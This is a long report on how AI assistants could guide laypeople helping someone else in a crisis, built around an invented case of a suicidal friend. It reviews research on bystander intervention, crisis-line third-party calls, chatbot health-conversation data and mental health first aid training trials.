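# How AI should coach people who are about to help someone else in a crisis

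## The helper, the person at risk and the AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot answer health and mental health questions from many millions of people, some of whom are asking about somebody else. They may want to know what to do because a friend has talked of suicide, a stranger has collapsed or a neighbour's partner has turned violent. Most of what is known about guiding such helpers predates chatbots. Crisis lines take calls from worried friends and relatives, ambulance dispatchers talk laypeople through chest compressions, and short courses teach the public how to approach someone in distress. An AI assistant that gets the same question has a similar job, but it usually can't ring back or send anyone.

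One invented case recurs throughout this report. Maya writes to an AI assistant at 11 p.m. Her friend Dan has messaged her that he is "done", and he has stopped answering. She is about to drive to his flat, twenty minutes away, and asks what to say to him.

A *bystander* is anyone without a professional role who witnesses or learns of another person's crisis. Maya became one when she read the message. She became a *helper* when she decided to go and asked an AI for guidance. The *person at risk* is the person in crisis, here Dan, who takes no part in the conversation with the AI.

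A *crisis* is a situation in which someone may soon come to serious harm, through suicide, illness, overdose or violence. Research on mental health often uses the word more narrowly. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who had turned to chatbots in their own mental health crises, defines such a crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. Maya can't tell whether Dan is in that state. The broader definition includes the word "may" to cover situations like hers, because advice could come too late if it waited until she was sure.

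What Maya tells the AI about Dan is a *third-party report*, an account of someone's state given by another person. Someone has to decide from this report whether there is *imminent risk*, meaning that serious harm is likely within a very short time unless someone acts. Trained people don't all make this judgement the same way. Vibrant (2024), the organisation that administers the US suicide and crisis line 988, notes that studies of crisis centres have found different rates of contacting emergency services. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2022) examined 172 calls about people at imminent risk in *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, and let each counsellor use their own understanding of the term.

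*Escalation* means bringing in police, an ambulance, a mobile crisis team or another authority. A mobile crisis team is a group of mental health workers who go to the person, usually in place of police. Whether Maya could get one depends on where Dan lives. As of 2024, 34 US states reported having these teams statewide, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows*.

### An adviser who never meets Dan

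Developers mostly design chat assistants for conversations between the assistant and one user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of what happens when other people are involved. They describe a "single-user assumption" built deep into the technology. Memory, permissions and personalisation all belong to one person, and the standard chat format has a single role for human input. They use *principal* for the user whose aims the assistant should serve. A *non-user* doesn't operate the assistant but is affected by it. Maya is the principal here and Dan is a non-user.

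Researchers have paid little attention to people in Dan's position. Chen and colleagues took 123 entries on people whom assistants had drawn in and sorted them by how each person became involved. Just 8 entries covered people involved only as information in someone else's dealings with an assistant. The researchers' examples for this group are mostly about privacy, such as a colleague's details in the user's mailbox, which is very different from a case where the absent person might die.

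Dan typed a few words. Maya read them in light of what she knows about him, got scared, and wrote a summary, which is all the AI has to go on. "Done" might mean done with his job, with an argument the two of them had last week, or with being alive. Maya may have a good idea which he meant, but she may also have left out the one fact that would settle it because it didn't seem important. She then has to remember the AI's advice on a doorstep after twenty minutes of anxious driving, put it into her own words, and hope Dan takes it the way the AI assumed he would. If he reacts differently, she is unlikely to get out her phone and type an update while he watches.

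A mistake could harm Dan more than Maya. She could lose a friendship or get hurt, but he could lose his life or find police at his door when he never asked for them. He hasn't agreed to any of this, including having his state of mind described to an AI.

If Dan had written to the AI himself, it could have asked him directly whether he was thinking of killing himself and whether he had the means to hand. It could also have tried to calm him and asked whether he would accept a call to his sister or an ambulance. Because Maya is the one writing, it can do none of these things. Human counsellors have the same problem when the caller is a friend or relative. As Gould and colleagues point out, counsellors who speak to a suicidal caller can often reduce the danger enough during the call that nobody needs to send emergency services. When someone else calls, the counsellor can't do this or observe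 any immediate effect on the person at risk.

Figures from the US Veterans Crisis Line fit this. *Reasons for contacting a crisis line and the initiation of emergency dispatches* covers calls, texts, emails and chats from 2017 to 2020. In an adjusted model, contacts that involved concern about a third party had about 2.4 times the odds of ending in an emergency dispatch, presumably partly because crisis line staff can't talk down a person who isn't on the line. But people may also wait to contact a crisis line about someone else until things already look bad, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of being unable to talk to the person at risk.

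An assistant's memory can also mislead it when the user asks about someone else. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had another AI model grade the answers twice, once with only the recent exchange and once with a profile of the user drawn from earlier chats. About one in four conversations that passed the first grading failed the second, because the advice was unsafe for that particular person. This is a good argument for using what the system already knows about its user. But when Maya asks about Dan, the stored profile describes Maya, and the AI can't learn about Dan's drinking from a record of her insomnia.

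But Maya can go to him in person, which no chatbot and few counsellors can do. She can knock, look at him, sit with him until morning, take him to a hospital, or phone a neighbour of his who could be at the door in two minutes. She also knows how he normally talks. And she may reach someone who would never have asked for help. Gould and colleagues report from earlier research that many suicidal people refuse or avoid the help available, and that they are more willing to disclose suicidal thoughts to family and friends than to mental health professionals.

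That changes what good AI advice looks like. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts, who regarded contact with other people as essential in a crisis, and concluded that a chatbot should work as a bridge to such contact. If Dan were the user, the hard part would be getting him to reach out to anyone. A third of the 53 people in the study's survey had gone to an AI because they feared that other people would judge them. When Maya is the user, she is already about to drive to Dan, and the AI's task is to help her support him well. However, the survey covered only people in their own crises, so it doesn't show how helpers use chatbots or whether the answers help them.

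### Talking, doing and keeping away

Maya mainly needs help with a conversation. So does someone whose brother is in psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality and may hear voices or hold frightening beliefs that argument won't change. In both cases the person at risk is awake, has his own views and can tell the helper to go away. Nobody can write the whole conversation in advance, because what the helper says next depends on the last reply.

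A cardiac arrest calls for a physical procedure. The person is unconscious, so there is nobody to persuade, and the helper has to call an ambulance and start pressing on the chest as soon as possible. The steps barely vary between adults, so experts can set them in advance and a voice on the phone can read them out. An opioid overdose is similar. The danger is that the person stops breathing, and the helper may have to give breaths or naloxone, a drug that reverses the effect of opioids.

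Violence often calls for distance and caution. Someone who hears a man hitting his wife next door could be injured by walking in, and could also make things worse for her later. The most useful response may be to phone for help from somewhere safe, or to wait and speak to her when she is alone. The husband may also be watching the helper or checking his wife's messages.

A real crisis can fall into more than one category. Dan may have swallowed pills before he stopped answering, in which case Maya will need medical instructions and the words she prepared will be useless. He may be holding a knife. So when Maya asks what to say, the AI also has to tell her, before she gets in the car, when talking is the wrong thing to do. The rest of this report gives the most space to suicidal crisis because it has the most evidence on guiding helpers.

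### How often people ask on someone else's behalf

There is no good current figure for how many calls to 988, formerly the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, come from people worried about someone else, but an old one is often repeated. Gould and colleagues cite preliminary data from 2011 that put these third parties at about 25% of calls. Applied to the nearly 2.2 million calls of 2019, that share gives about 550,000 calls a year, assuming it hadn't changed in eight years. More recent work still uses the 25% figure. *Demographics and Use of an Addiction Helpline for Concerned Significant Others* presents it as something that "one study found", without mentioning that the data were preliminary.

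A newer count from a single state is far lower. Nebraska DHHS's *988 NE Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Fiscal Year 2025 Summary Report* (2025) covers 26,315 calls between July 2024 and June 2025. Adults calling about themselves made up 75% of callers and third parties 4%. About 4% of calls came from professionals, such as teachers and mental health workers, calling on someone's behalf. The report doesn't make clear whether these are the same calls, but even if they are separate, the total is about 8%.

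Nebraska may be unusual, or its counsellors may code calls differently (a mother who rings about her son and ends up talking about herself could be counted either way). The mix of callers may also have changed since 2011. National statistics don't show which explanation is right. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the federal agency responsible for 988 measures the line's capacity mainly by how many contacts arrive, what share get a response and how quickly, none of which shows whom a call was about. It seems wise to treat 25% as a rough early estimate and to expect today's share to be lower, perhaps much lower. Even at Nebraska's 4%, the 2019 call volume would have included some 88,000 calls about another person.

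The share also depends on which service people call. *Role of the police in linking individuals experiencing mental health crises*, a 2012 study, found 492 calls about mental health crises in one year in a police district of 198,000 people. About half came from laypeople calling about someone else, with 34% from neighbours and bystanders and 15% from family or friends. The person in crisis made 19% of the calls. Police get a particular sort of call, though, and 46% of these cases involved a nuisance or danger to others.

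For chatbots, the best data come from Microsoft. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. One in seven conversations about symptoms or medical conditions concerned someone other than the user, typically a child, an ageing parent or a partner. Of the conversations about emotional wellbeing, 72% were about the user, 7.6% about a dependent and 7.8% about someone else, with the rest unclear. A conversation about an adult friend like Dan would fall in that 7.8%.

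The Microsoft team also grouped conversations by topic, and 11.5% of the emotional-wellbeing ones were about supporting children, friends or family members with emotional or behavioural difficulties. Emotional wellbeing accounts for roughly 4% of all the health conversations, so this is about one health conversation in 220. Most of those are probably about a teenager's moods or a partner's stress, and the study didn't count emergencies separately. Conversations about symptoms and emotional health become more common in the evening and at night, when clinics are shut, so it is plausible that someone like Maya would write at 11 p.m.

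The ChatGPT data from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show a similar pattern. Between 46% and 64% of health conversations, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. Women asked about a dependent more often than men did in Nigeria (11% of their health conversations against 1%), Pakistan (9% against 4%) and Brazil (6% against 1%). In India, the figure was 3% for both. The users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, so these percentages may not be representative of their countries.

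Requests like Maya's will probably become more common because more people are taking such questions to chatbots. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the number of young Americans who get mental health advice from chatbots at about 8.2 million, or nearly a fifth of the age group, up from 13.1% a year earlier. They were asking for themselves, but people who take their own troubles to a chatbot seem likely to take a friend's there too. Some people will start helping because a chatbot alerted them, since OpenAI lets ChatGPT notify a user's trusted contact of a serious safety concern without sharing the conversation. Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, a summary of the Copilot findings, says people who ask on behalf of others need clearer guidance on consent, privacy and where to turn when things get worse.

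## Why bystanders act or hold back, and what acting can cost them

When Maya opens a chat with an AI, she has already got further than many bystanders do. The social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley divided helping into five steps. A bystander has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know how to help, and then do it. People can drop out at any step. For example, a man who mistakes screams next door for a television programme won't consider whether to ring the police. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a reference article on this work, adds that there are good reasons to hold back. Few people have any preparation for emergencies, and stepping in can mean physical danger or a court appearance later.

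The two researchers' best-known experiment concerns the third step, responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) sat each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a man who said he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask the others what they were doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to go for help.

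Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, about two minutes in. So did 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds in the first group to 93 in the second and 166 in the third. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, in which each person is less likely to help when others are present.

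A victim can be about as likely to get help from a group as from one bystander, and the main difference is that the group's help comes later. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Two bystanders at 62% each give 1 − 0.38², or 86%, and five at 31% give 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The figure for one person alone is 85%. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone bystander would have gone for help about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have done so.

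Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided, torn between the guilt of doing nothing and the embarrassment of overreacting. But everyone who went for help did so within three minutes, although the researchers waited for six. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) see inaction as closer to a reflex than a choice, because the presence of others increases a bystander's distress, which sets off avoidance and freezing. An AI coaching an undecided person may need to give them a reason to act, whereas a frozen person probably needs a single small instruction.

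### Danger and crowds outside the laboratory

In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) later combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 people and confirmed that the presence of others reduces helping. The average reduction was 0.35 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when the risk of helping was physical. The team argues that people recognise dangerous emergencies as real faster and more clearly, which stirs them up more and makes them more likely to help.

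An earlier experiment by Fischer suggests that the presence of another bystander deters people less when the danger is greater. The Psychologist reported that participants had the chance to help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

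In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed CCTV footage of 219 real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%. Intervening could mean making a calming gesture, standing between the parties, pulling an aggressor away, or comforting or treating a victim.

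As the researchers point out, this doesn't refute the bystander effect, because they looked at whether anyone helped, not at how likely each person was to help. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most did nothing that the coders counted. The true share of helpers may be higher, since the footage had no sound and a bystander who shouted that she was calling the police wouldn't have been counted. *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?* (Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues, 2022) examined 80 filmed conflicts and also found that danger drew people in, with bystanders 19 times more likely to intervene when it was present.

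Dan's message has none of these signals, since nobody is shouting or bleeding. If he sent it to a group chat, five other friends may have read it too, each in a separate room and unable to see what the others are doing, much like the participants in the seizure experiment. People may well be less likely to respond to a suicidal crisis that arrives by text than to a fight on the street, although none of these studies tested that.

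### Where an AI can help, and a user who wants to hear that it's nothing

Someone who asks an AI for guidance has usually noticed the problem and at least partly accepted responsibility for it. The remaining steps are interpreting the situation, knowing how to help, and acting. After the seizure experiment, Darley and Latané gave 65 students a list of thoughts and asked which had crossed their minds. Only three were common: 26 students hadn't known exactly what was happening, 20 had thought it must be fake, and 18 hadn't known what to do. An adviser could have helped with all three.

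Maya's first difficulty is that she doesn't know what "done" means. The AI doesn't know either, but it can tell her that such a message followed by silence is reason enough to find out. It can probably help most with know-how, because it can tell her in seconds what she would otherwise have to remember from a course, much as ambulance dispatchers talk callers through chest compressions. To get her to act, it should begin its answer with one thing she can do in the next minute, such as ringing Dan or the neighbour who could reach him first. Maya is hesitating as the students in their cubicles did, and a page of background reading would make her hesitate longer.

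Someone who has only half accepted responsibility can also let go of it. If others have seen the message, the AI can ask who they are and suggest that Maya give each of them a job, so that one keeps calling Dan and another contacts his sister while Maya drives. There is some risk that Maya will treat the AI as another bystander and feel that telling it has dealt with the matter. The 1968 data are slightly reassuring, because all the students who believed the other listener was a premedical student with emergency-ward experience still went for help, but there were only five of them.

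The scheme works less well for a user who wants to be told that nothing is wrong. Suppose Maya had written, "Dan says he's done, but he's always dramatic. He'll be fine by morning, right?" She has noticed the message, but she hasn't accepted responsibility, and she wants the AI to interpret it as harmless so she can go to bed.

Reassurance would probably do that. When the experimenter in the seizure study pretended to check on the victim and reported that everything was under control, the students accepted this "with obvious relief". They had reason to think that somebody had looked, but the AI hasn't checked on Dan. If it replies that he is probably just venting, Maya will have no reason to ask what she could do for him.

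The opposite mistake is to treat every gloomy text as an emergency. Maya knows Dan and the AI doesn't, so her view that he is "always dramatic" counts as evidence. If the AI brushes it aside, she may not ask next time. It should say that nobody can tell from one message how serious this is, ask why this one worried her enough to write, and suggest ringing him now, which is the quickest check. If he picks up and complains about his boss, the call has taken five minutes, and if he doesn't pick up, she has more reason to worry. This advice is an inference from the five steps, since none of the experiments included an adviser.

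### Trials of bystander programmes

Universities and schools have tried for years to move people through these steps, mostly to prevent sexual assault and dating violence. Their bystander programmes teach students to spot warning signs and step in, for instance when a group at a party is taking a very drunk person up to a bedroom. Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith (2019), in *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault*, reviewed 27 controlled studies, 25 of them from the United States. The table gives the average differences between trained and untrained students, in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour training, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

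| Outcome | 1 to 4 months after training | 6 months or more after training |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an assault or its warning signs | no clear effect | no clear effect (one study) |
| Seeing that a situation calls for intervention | 0.39 | 1.56 (one study) |
| Taking responsibility | 0.32 | no studies |
| Knowing what to do | 0.63 (one study) | no studies |
| Confidence in one's ability to help | 0.50 | no clear effect (one study) |
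| Intention to help | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Reported intervention | 0.27 | no clear effect |
| Committing sexual assault | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Students' confidence rose almost twice as much as the help they reported giving, and the change in reported help had faded by six months. Even that change may be overstated, because the studies relied on students' own accounts, for example of whether they had walked a drunk friend home, and students who have just taken a course on stepping in know which answer the researchers hope for. In 17 of the 21 randomised trials, the reviewers saw a high risk of some further bias, typically because the people testing the programme had developed it or had close ties to its developers.

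Kettrey and colleagues also raise a doubt about the theory. Changes in knowledge and attitudes are supposed to change behaviour, but the evidence that knowledge and attitudes changed was inconsistent, even though reported intervention improved. The review couldn't test the causal chain directly. The five steps may still be useful for working out which step a particular helper is stuck on, even if they turn out to be a poor account of what makes people act.

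Potential victims care most about whether violence falls, and on that measure the results are disappointing. *Preventing Sexual Violence*, a review of prevention efforts from 1985 to 2018, concludes that many programmes change people's ideas but not their behaviour. On average, the bystander programmes it reviewed had no detectable effect on how many people committed or suffered sexual violence.

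The choice of measure may explain part of this. The studies in the Kettrey review relied on trained students' reports of whether they themselves had assaulted anyone. A programme could teach students to interrupt other people's assaults without changing those reports. In another review, *Sexual and Dating Violence Prevention Programs for Male Youth*, 20 of 52 results on behaviour were significant, but none of the studies measured whether fewer people became victims. Trials that follow whole schools are more likely to detect such a change. According to *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth*, a randomised trial of the Green Dot programme in high schools found that students committed and suffered less violence.

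A trial in Vietnam also had a favourable result. Yount, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of GlobalConsent, a Web-Based Social Norms Edutainment Program*, randomly assigned 793 male students in Hanoi to an online course on sexual violence or one on general health. A year later, the odds of students reporting that they had committed two or more sexually violent acts were 1.3 times their starting level in the sexual violence course and 2.7 times in the health course. The odds of reporting any bystander action fell to 0.7 and 0.5 times their starting level, respectively. The Covid pandemic began during that year, when students presumably had fewer chances to step in. The sexual violence course also taught consent and empathy, so the bystander training may not have caused the difference between the groups.

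One advantage of an AI over these courses is that it can give guidance on the night of the party, when a student may have forgotten the lesson. None of these trials tested this kind of guidance.

### How often helpers get hurt

Anyone who encourages bystanders to step in needs some idea of the risk to them. *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined 93 CCTV clips from the same three cities for attacks on bystanders. Of the 337 people who only tried to calm things down, 12 (3.6%) were physically attacked, compared with one of the 602 who stayed out of it. Most of the injured helpers took a single hit or several shoves, and nobody used a weapon on them.

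Other settings are more dangerous. In an earlier study of assaults in Copenhagen known to the police, just over one in ten people who tried to calm a fight were attacked, a rate that Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) still describes as quite low. Liebst and colleagues also cite a survey in which 5.8% of bystanders reported harm or threats after stepping into young people's arguments involving relatives, and 17.8% after stepping into sexual assaults. In their own footage, people who seemed to know one of the parties faced a risk of about 5%, compared with 2% for strangers, though they consider this link only moderately robust.

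These risks all come from cases where people chose to intervene. Other bystanders may have stayed back because they saw that a man was too drunk or too strong for them. If an AI persuades hesitant people to step in, it could send them into those fights, and the 3.6% figure wouldn't apply. However, the severity of the conflict made no detectable difference to the risk in the footage, which counts against this worry.

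Evidence that stepping in helps the victim is also limited. The researchers writing in Discover Society report a "clear impression", from hundreds of recordings, that persistent efforts to calm people down work with few exceptions. Violent Interactions' *Consequences of bystander intervention during interpersonal conflicts in public space*, which describes a research project on this question, warns that some interventions neither solve the conflict nor protect the victim, and that few researchers have studied the consequences.

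Water, fire, gas and electricity can harm a rescuer in the same way they harmed the first person. Darley and Latané mention swimming out to a drowning person as help that takes skill and may be dangerous. A panicking swimmer can grab the rescuer and push them under. The death rate among rescuers is hard to estimate because their deaths make the news, while many successful rescues leave no record. An AI can give sound advice without knowing that rate. It should tell the person to call for help, throw something that floats or reach out with a pole, and stay out of the water.

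Maya could face a similar danger. If she smells gas at Dan's door, she should stay outside and call the fire service. But driving is probably the most likely way for her to get hurt tonight, so the AI should suggest that someone else make the phone calls while she drives.

### Confronting an abusive partner

Footage from city centres is a poor guide to violence at home. On the street, bystanders are usually around and the helper may never see the people involved again. Those people can also leave separately, whereas a woman whose husband hits her goes back indoors with him.

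Suppose a neighbour hears a man beating his wife, and the next day tells him that he knows and that it has to stop. The husband may assume that his wife talked. Once the neighbour goes home, she is alone with her husband, who can punish her that evening and afterwards take her phone or forbid her to see the neighbour. She may conclude that letting people know is dangerous and deny the abuse the next time someone asks. Abuse is often a way of controlling a partner, so a challenge from outside, or a sign that she is preparing to leave, can make him more violent. He may also attack the neighbour, who, unlike her, chose to take that risk.

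If the neighbour asks an AI to help him write the husband a stern message, it should therefore advise against sending one and explain why. It should be just as careful with messages to the wife, because her husband may read them. "Are you free for coffee?" is safer than "Did he hit you again?" Speaking to her alone also gives her a say, and she usually knows better than anyone what sets him off. During an attack, however, waiting until she is alone could be more dangerous, and the neighbour should ring the police from somewhere safe.

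### Distracting, delegating, documenting and checking in

Bystander courses often teach indirect ways to help in cases like this. Bystanders can *distract* by interrupting without accusing anybody, for instance by knocking to ask about a parcel. They can *delegate* by bringing in someone better placed, such as the police, a security guard or a relative whom the husband respects. They can *document* what happened by writing it down or recording it, with dates and times. They can also *check in* by asking the person afterwards whether she is all right and what she would like to happen.

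Knocking on the door puts the neighbour face to face with an angry man, so it's a bad idea if he sounds armed or out of control. If nobody has called for help yet, filming delays the call. Notes and recordings are safest with the neighbour, since the husband may search his wife's phone, and she should decide whether anyone else sees them.

There is little evidence on how well these options work, and the ones that look safest have been studied least. Courses teach the options together, and Kettrey and colleagues call for trials that compare one kind of programme with another. The CCTV studies mostly concern people who intervened directly by gesturing, blocking or pulling someone away, and silent footage can't show whether somebody changed the subject.

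Some evidence suggests that most people can manage to delegate. The students who acted in the seizure experiment reported the emergency and left the treatment to others. Men were no quicker than women, and believing that a more qualified person was listening made no detectable difference. Darley and Latané suggest that reporting an emergency, unlike breaking up a fight, takes no particular strength or skill. Reporting is therefore a sensible default for an AI to suggest when it can't tell how strong, trained or sober its user is. However, the victim was a tape recording, and the experiment only measured whether people fetched help.

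### What helping does to the helper

Liebst and colleagues note that people who intervene may develop symptoms of traumatic stress. They may also feel good about having helped, particularly compared with those who did nothing and feel bad about it. Holding back can also cause distress, as it did within minutes for the students who trembled in their cubicles.

How hard this is on Maya afterwards will depend a lot on how the night ends, and she controls only part of that. Dan may be furious that she came, or he may die although she did everything right. An AI can ask her to take the next step without making her responsible for the outcome. Telling her that his life is in her hands might get her moving, but she would have to live with having been told that. The AI can also suggest that she ring a friend of her own before she leaves, so that she has someone to talk to at three in the morning.

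All of this matters more if Maya is fourteen. Many adolescents already ask chatbots for mental health advice, so some helpers will probably be children. Schools train pupils of that age to step in. *Evaluating Mentors in Violence Prevention* (Pagani, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) studied a programme against gender-based violence among 1,396 British pupils who were 11 to 14 at the start. Kettrey and colleagues found no significant difference between school and college students in how much training changed reported intervention, though only five of their 27 studies took place in secondary schools. But keeping a suicidal friend alive overnight is a much bigger task than persuading a classmate to stop harassing someone.

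A fourteen-year-old probably can't drive to Dan, may have promised him she would keep quiet, and may believe that telling an adult would betray him. The AI should tell her plainly that this is too much for one young person to handle alone, and that getting an adult involved now is the most useful thing she can do for him. It can suggest what to say when she wakes her mother. If she can't reach an adult, she can call the emergency number or a crisis line herself.

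Sometimes the nearest adult is the one causing the harm. A boy who hears his father hitting his mother is a bystander, but he is also at risk himself. He should not step between his parents. If he can, he should get to a neighbour's or another safe place and call for help from there. If a girl wants to help a friend whose father is violent, an AI that tells her to inform the friend's parents could make things worse for him, so it should first ask which adult she trusts.

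## What mental health first aid training does for helpers and for those they help

Mental health first aid is the help that a trained member of the public gives someone until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. Betty Kitchener, an educator who had used mental health services herself, and the researcher Tony Jorm launched a training course in Australia in 2000, modelled on ordinary first aid. More than 8 million people in 30 countries have since taken it (Morgan, Wright and colleagues, *Receiving support for mental health problems from family and friends*, 2025). Anyone who wants an AI to coach people like Maya would probably start with this course, because it teaches laypeople much the same job and researchers have tested it repeatedly.

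The standard version lasts 12 hours and covers depression, anxiety, psychosis and substance problems, along with crises such as suicidal thoughts, panic attacks and overdoses. Trainees learn an action plan with the acronym ALGEE:

- *Approach the person, assess and assist with any crisis.* Maya would get to Dan, find out whether he is thinking of suicide or has taken anything, and deal with that before anything else.
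- *Listen and communicate without judging.* She would let him explain what "done" means and not tell him to pull himself together.
- *Give support and information.* Support can be practical, such as sleeping on his sofa tonight. Information might be that depression is common and treatable.
- *Encourage professional help*, for instance from his doctor.
- *Encourage other supports*, such as his sister, his friends or things he can do for himself.

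Only the first step deals with emergencies. The rest would suit a friend who has been low for weeks just as well.

Gatekeeper training is narrower than mental health first aid training. Its short courses teach laypeople to notice suicide risk, ask about it and refer the person to help. QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) teaches them to question the person about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to somebody who can give it. ASIST (Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training) is a two-day workshop where participants also practise agreeing with the person on how to stay safe for now. Neither course would teach Maya much about panic attacks or drinking.

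### Advice chosen by vote

The advice in the mental health first aid course comes mostly from experts' votes. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* explains that researchers can't randomly assign a suicidal man's friends to say one thing or another to him. Instead they use the Delphi method, in which panel members rate a list of statements separately, see how everyone else rated them, and then rate the disputed ones again. For the first suicide guidelines, Kelly, Jorm and colleagues asked 22 professionals, 10 people who had been suicidal and 6 carers to rate 114 statements, and the panels accepted 30 (*Development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, 2008).

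Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014), in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They gathered advice from 66 websites (including wikiHow), five books, four journal articles and six courses, including QPR and ASIST. They dropped anything too vague to act on, such as "try to connect with the suicidal person". Then a panel of 41 professionals and a panel of 35 people who had been suicidal rated 436 statements over three rounds. A statement needed at least 80% of each panel to call it essential or important, and 164 passed.

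The vote excludes advice that either group thinks is bad, but it doesn't exclude mistakes that both groups share. It also leaves gaps in the guidelines. Of those who had been suicidal, 76% wanted helpers to remind the person that they are loved and would be missed, but only 33% of the professionals agreed, so the statement was left out. The panels accepted none of the nine statements about removing things the person might use to kill themselves, because they didn't agree on when and how a first aider should do it. If Maya asks whether to take Dan's pills away, she won't find an answer in these guidelines.

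The 2014 study had no panel of carers either, because the researchers had found them hard to recruit the first time, so nobody voted as a friend or relative who had tried to follow such advice in a crisis. An AI that draws on the guidelines should therefore present them as what experts recommend, and shouldn't claim that studies have shown them to work.

### What trainees gain

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of Mental Health First Aid training* (Morgan, Ross and Reavley, 2018) combined 18 controlled trials with a total of 5,936 participants. The table shows how much better trainees did than the comparison groups, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically compatible with no effect.

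| Outcome | Right after the course | Up to 6 months | More than 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of mental health first aid | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in helping | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.21* |
| Intention to help | 0.75 | 0.55* | 0.26* |
| Amount of help given | −0.06* | 0.23 | no studies |
| Quality of help given | 0.73* | −0.01* | 0.25* |
| Mental health of the people helped | no studies | 0.14* | −0.09* |

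The last column is based on only two trials. The evidence is best for knowledge, because trainees took a true-or-false test rather than reporting how much they had learned, but the gain is modest in absolute terms. *Effectiveness of Mental Health First Aid Training in Sweden* (Svensson and Hansson, 2014) describes a trial of 406 people, most of them public employees. Six months after the course, trainees' average score on a 16-question test had risen from 7.2 to 8.7, while the control group's stayed at 7.3.

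The effects are smaller for outcomes closer to the person at risk. At follow-ups of up to six months, trainees said they had given somewhat more help than the comparison groups. Only two studies measured whether trainees gave better help, and there was no sign that they did. These results come from trainees' own accounts, which may be too favourable, as in the bystander trials. Morgan and colleagues judged at most one study to be at low risk of bias for each outcome in the first five rows, except the knowledge test.

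When the comparison group got some other mental health training, the difference in the amount of help disappeared. In one trial, the other training was just the course manual and four weekly emails reminding people to read it. This could mean that written information does about as much as a classroom course, which would be encouraging for AI coaching, or that neither does much.

How confident people feel after the course is a poor guide to what they will do. *A systematic review of the impact of Mental Health First Aid* (Yeoh, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 studies of students in medicine, nursing, pharmacy and related fields. Confidence rose in all 20 studies that measured it with numbers. But in one simulation with 36 pharmacy students, 96% felt confident that they could direct someone to professional help, and only 50% took the right steps when they had to do it. The same group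 underestimated how well they could approach a person, and students in another simulation rated themselves lower than their tutors and the simulated patients rated them.

Trainees mostly believe that they have helped. *Experiences in applying skills learned in a mental health first aid training* (Jorm, Kitchener and Mugford, 2005) reports answers from 94 people, given 19 to 21 months after the course. By then, 73 of them had met somebody who seemed to have a mental health problem. Of those 73, 44 said they had definitely been able to help, ten thought they had, and none said they had not. The rest were unsure or didn't answer. One mother had kept sending faxes to a daughter who had broken off contact after a psychotic episode. She believed the faxes were why her daughter came back, which may be true, but nobody asked the daughter.

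### Whether the people they help get better

The most direct attempt to ask the people being helped is a trial with parents of teenagers. In *Does Mental Health First Aid training improve the mental health*, Morgan, Fischer and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 384 Australian parents with a child aged 12 to 15 to either a 14-hour youth version of the course or a 15-hour Red Cross course on resuscitation, wounds and poisoning, which the researchers didn't expect to affect anyone's mental health. Interviewers who didn't know which course a parent had been assigned phoned parent and teenager separately at the start, after one year and after two years.

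Parents assigned to the mental health course scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on knowledge than those in the Red Cross group after one year, and 0.26 higher after two. Their confidence and intentions were also slightly higher at one year. But the trial found no clear benefit for the teenagers. Based on the teenagers' own answers, the share who probably had a mental disorder went from 13% to 12% to 6% in the mental health group and stayed at about 7% in the Red Cross group. This difference in trend could easily be due to chance.

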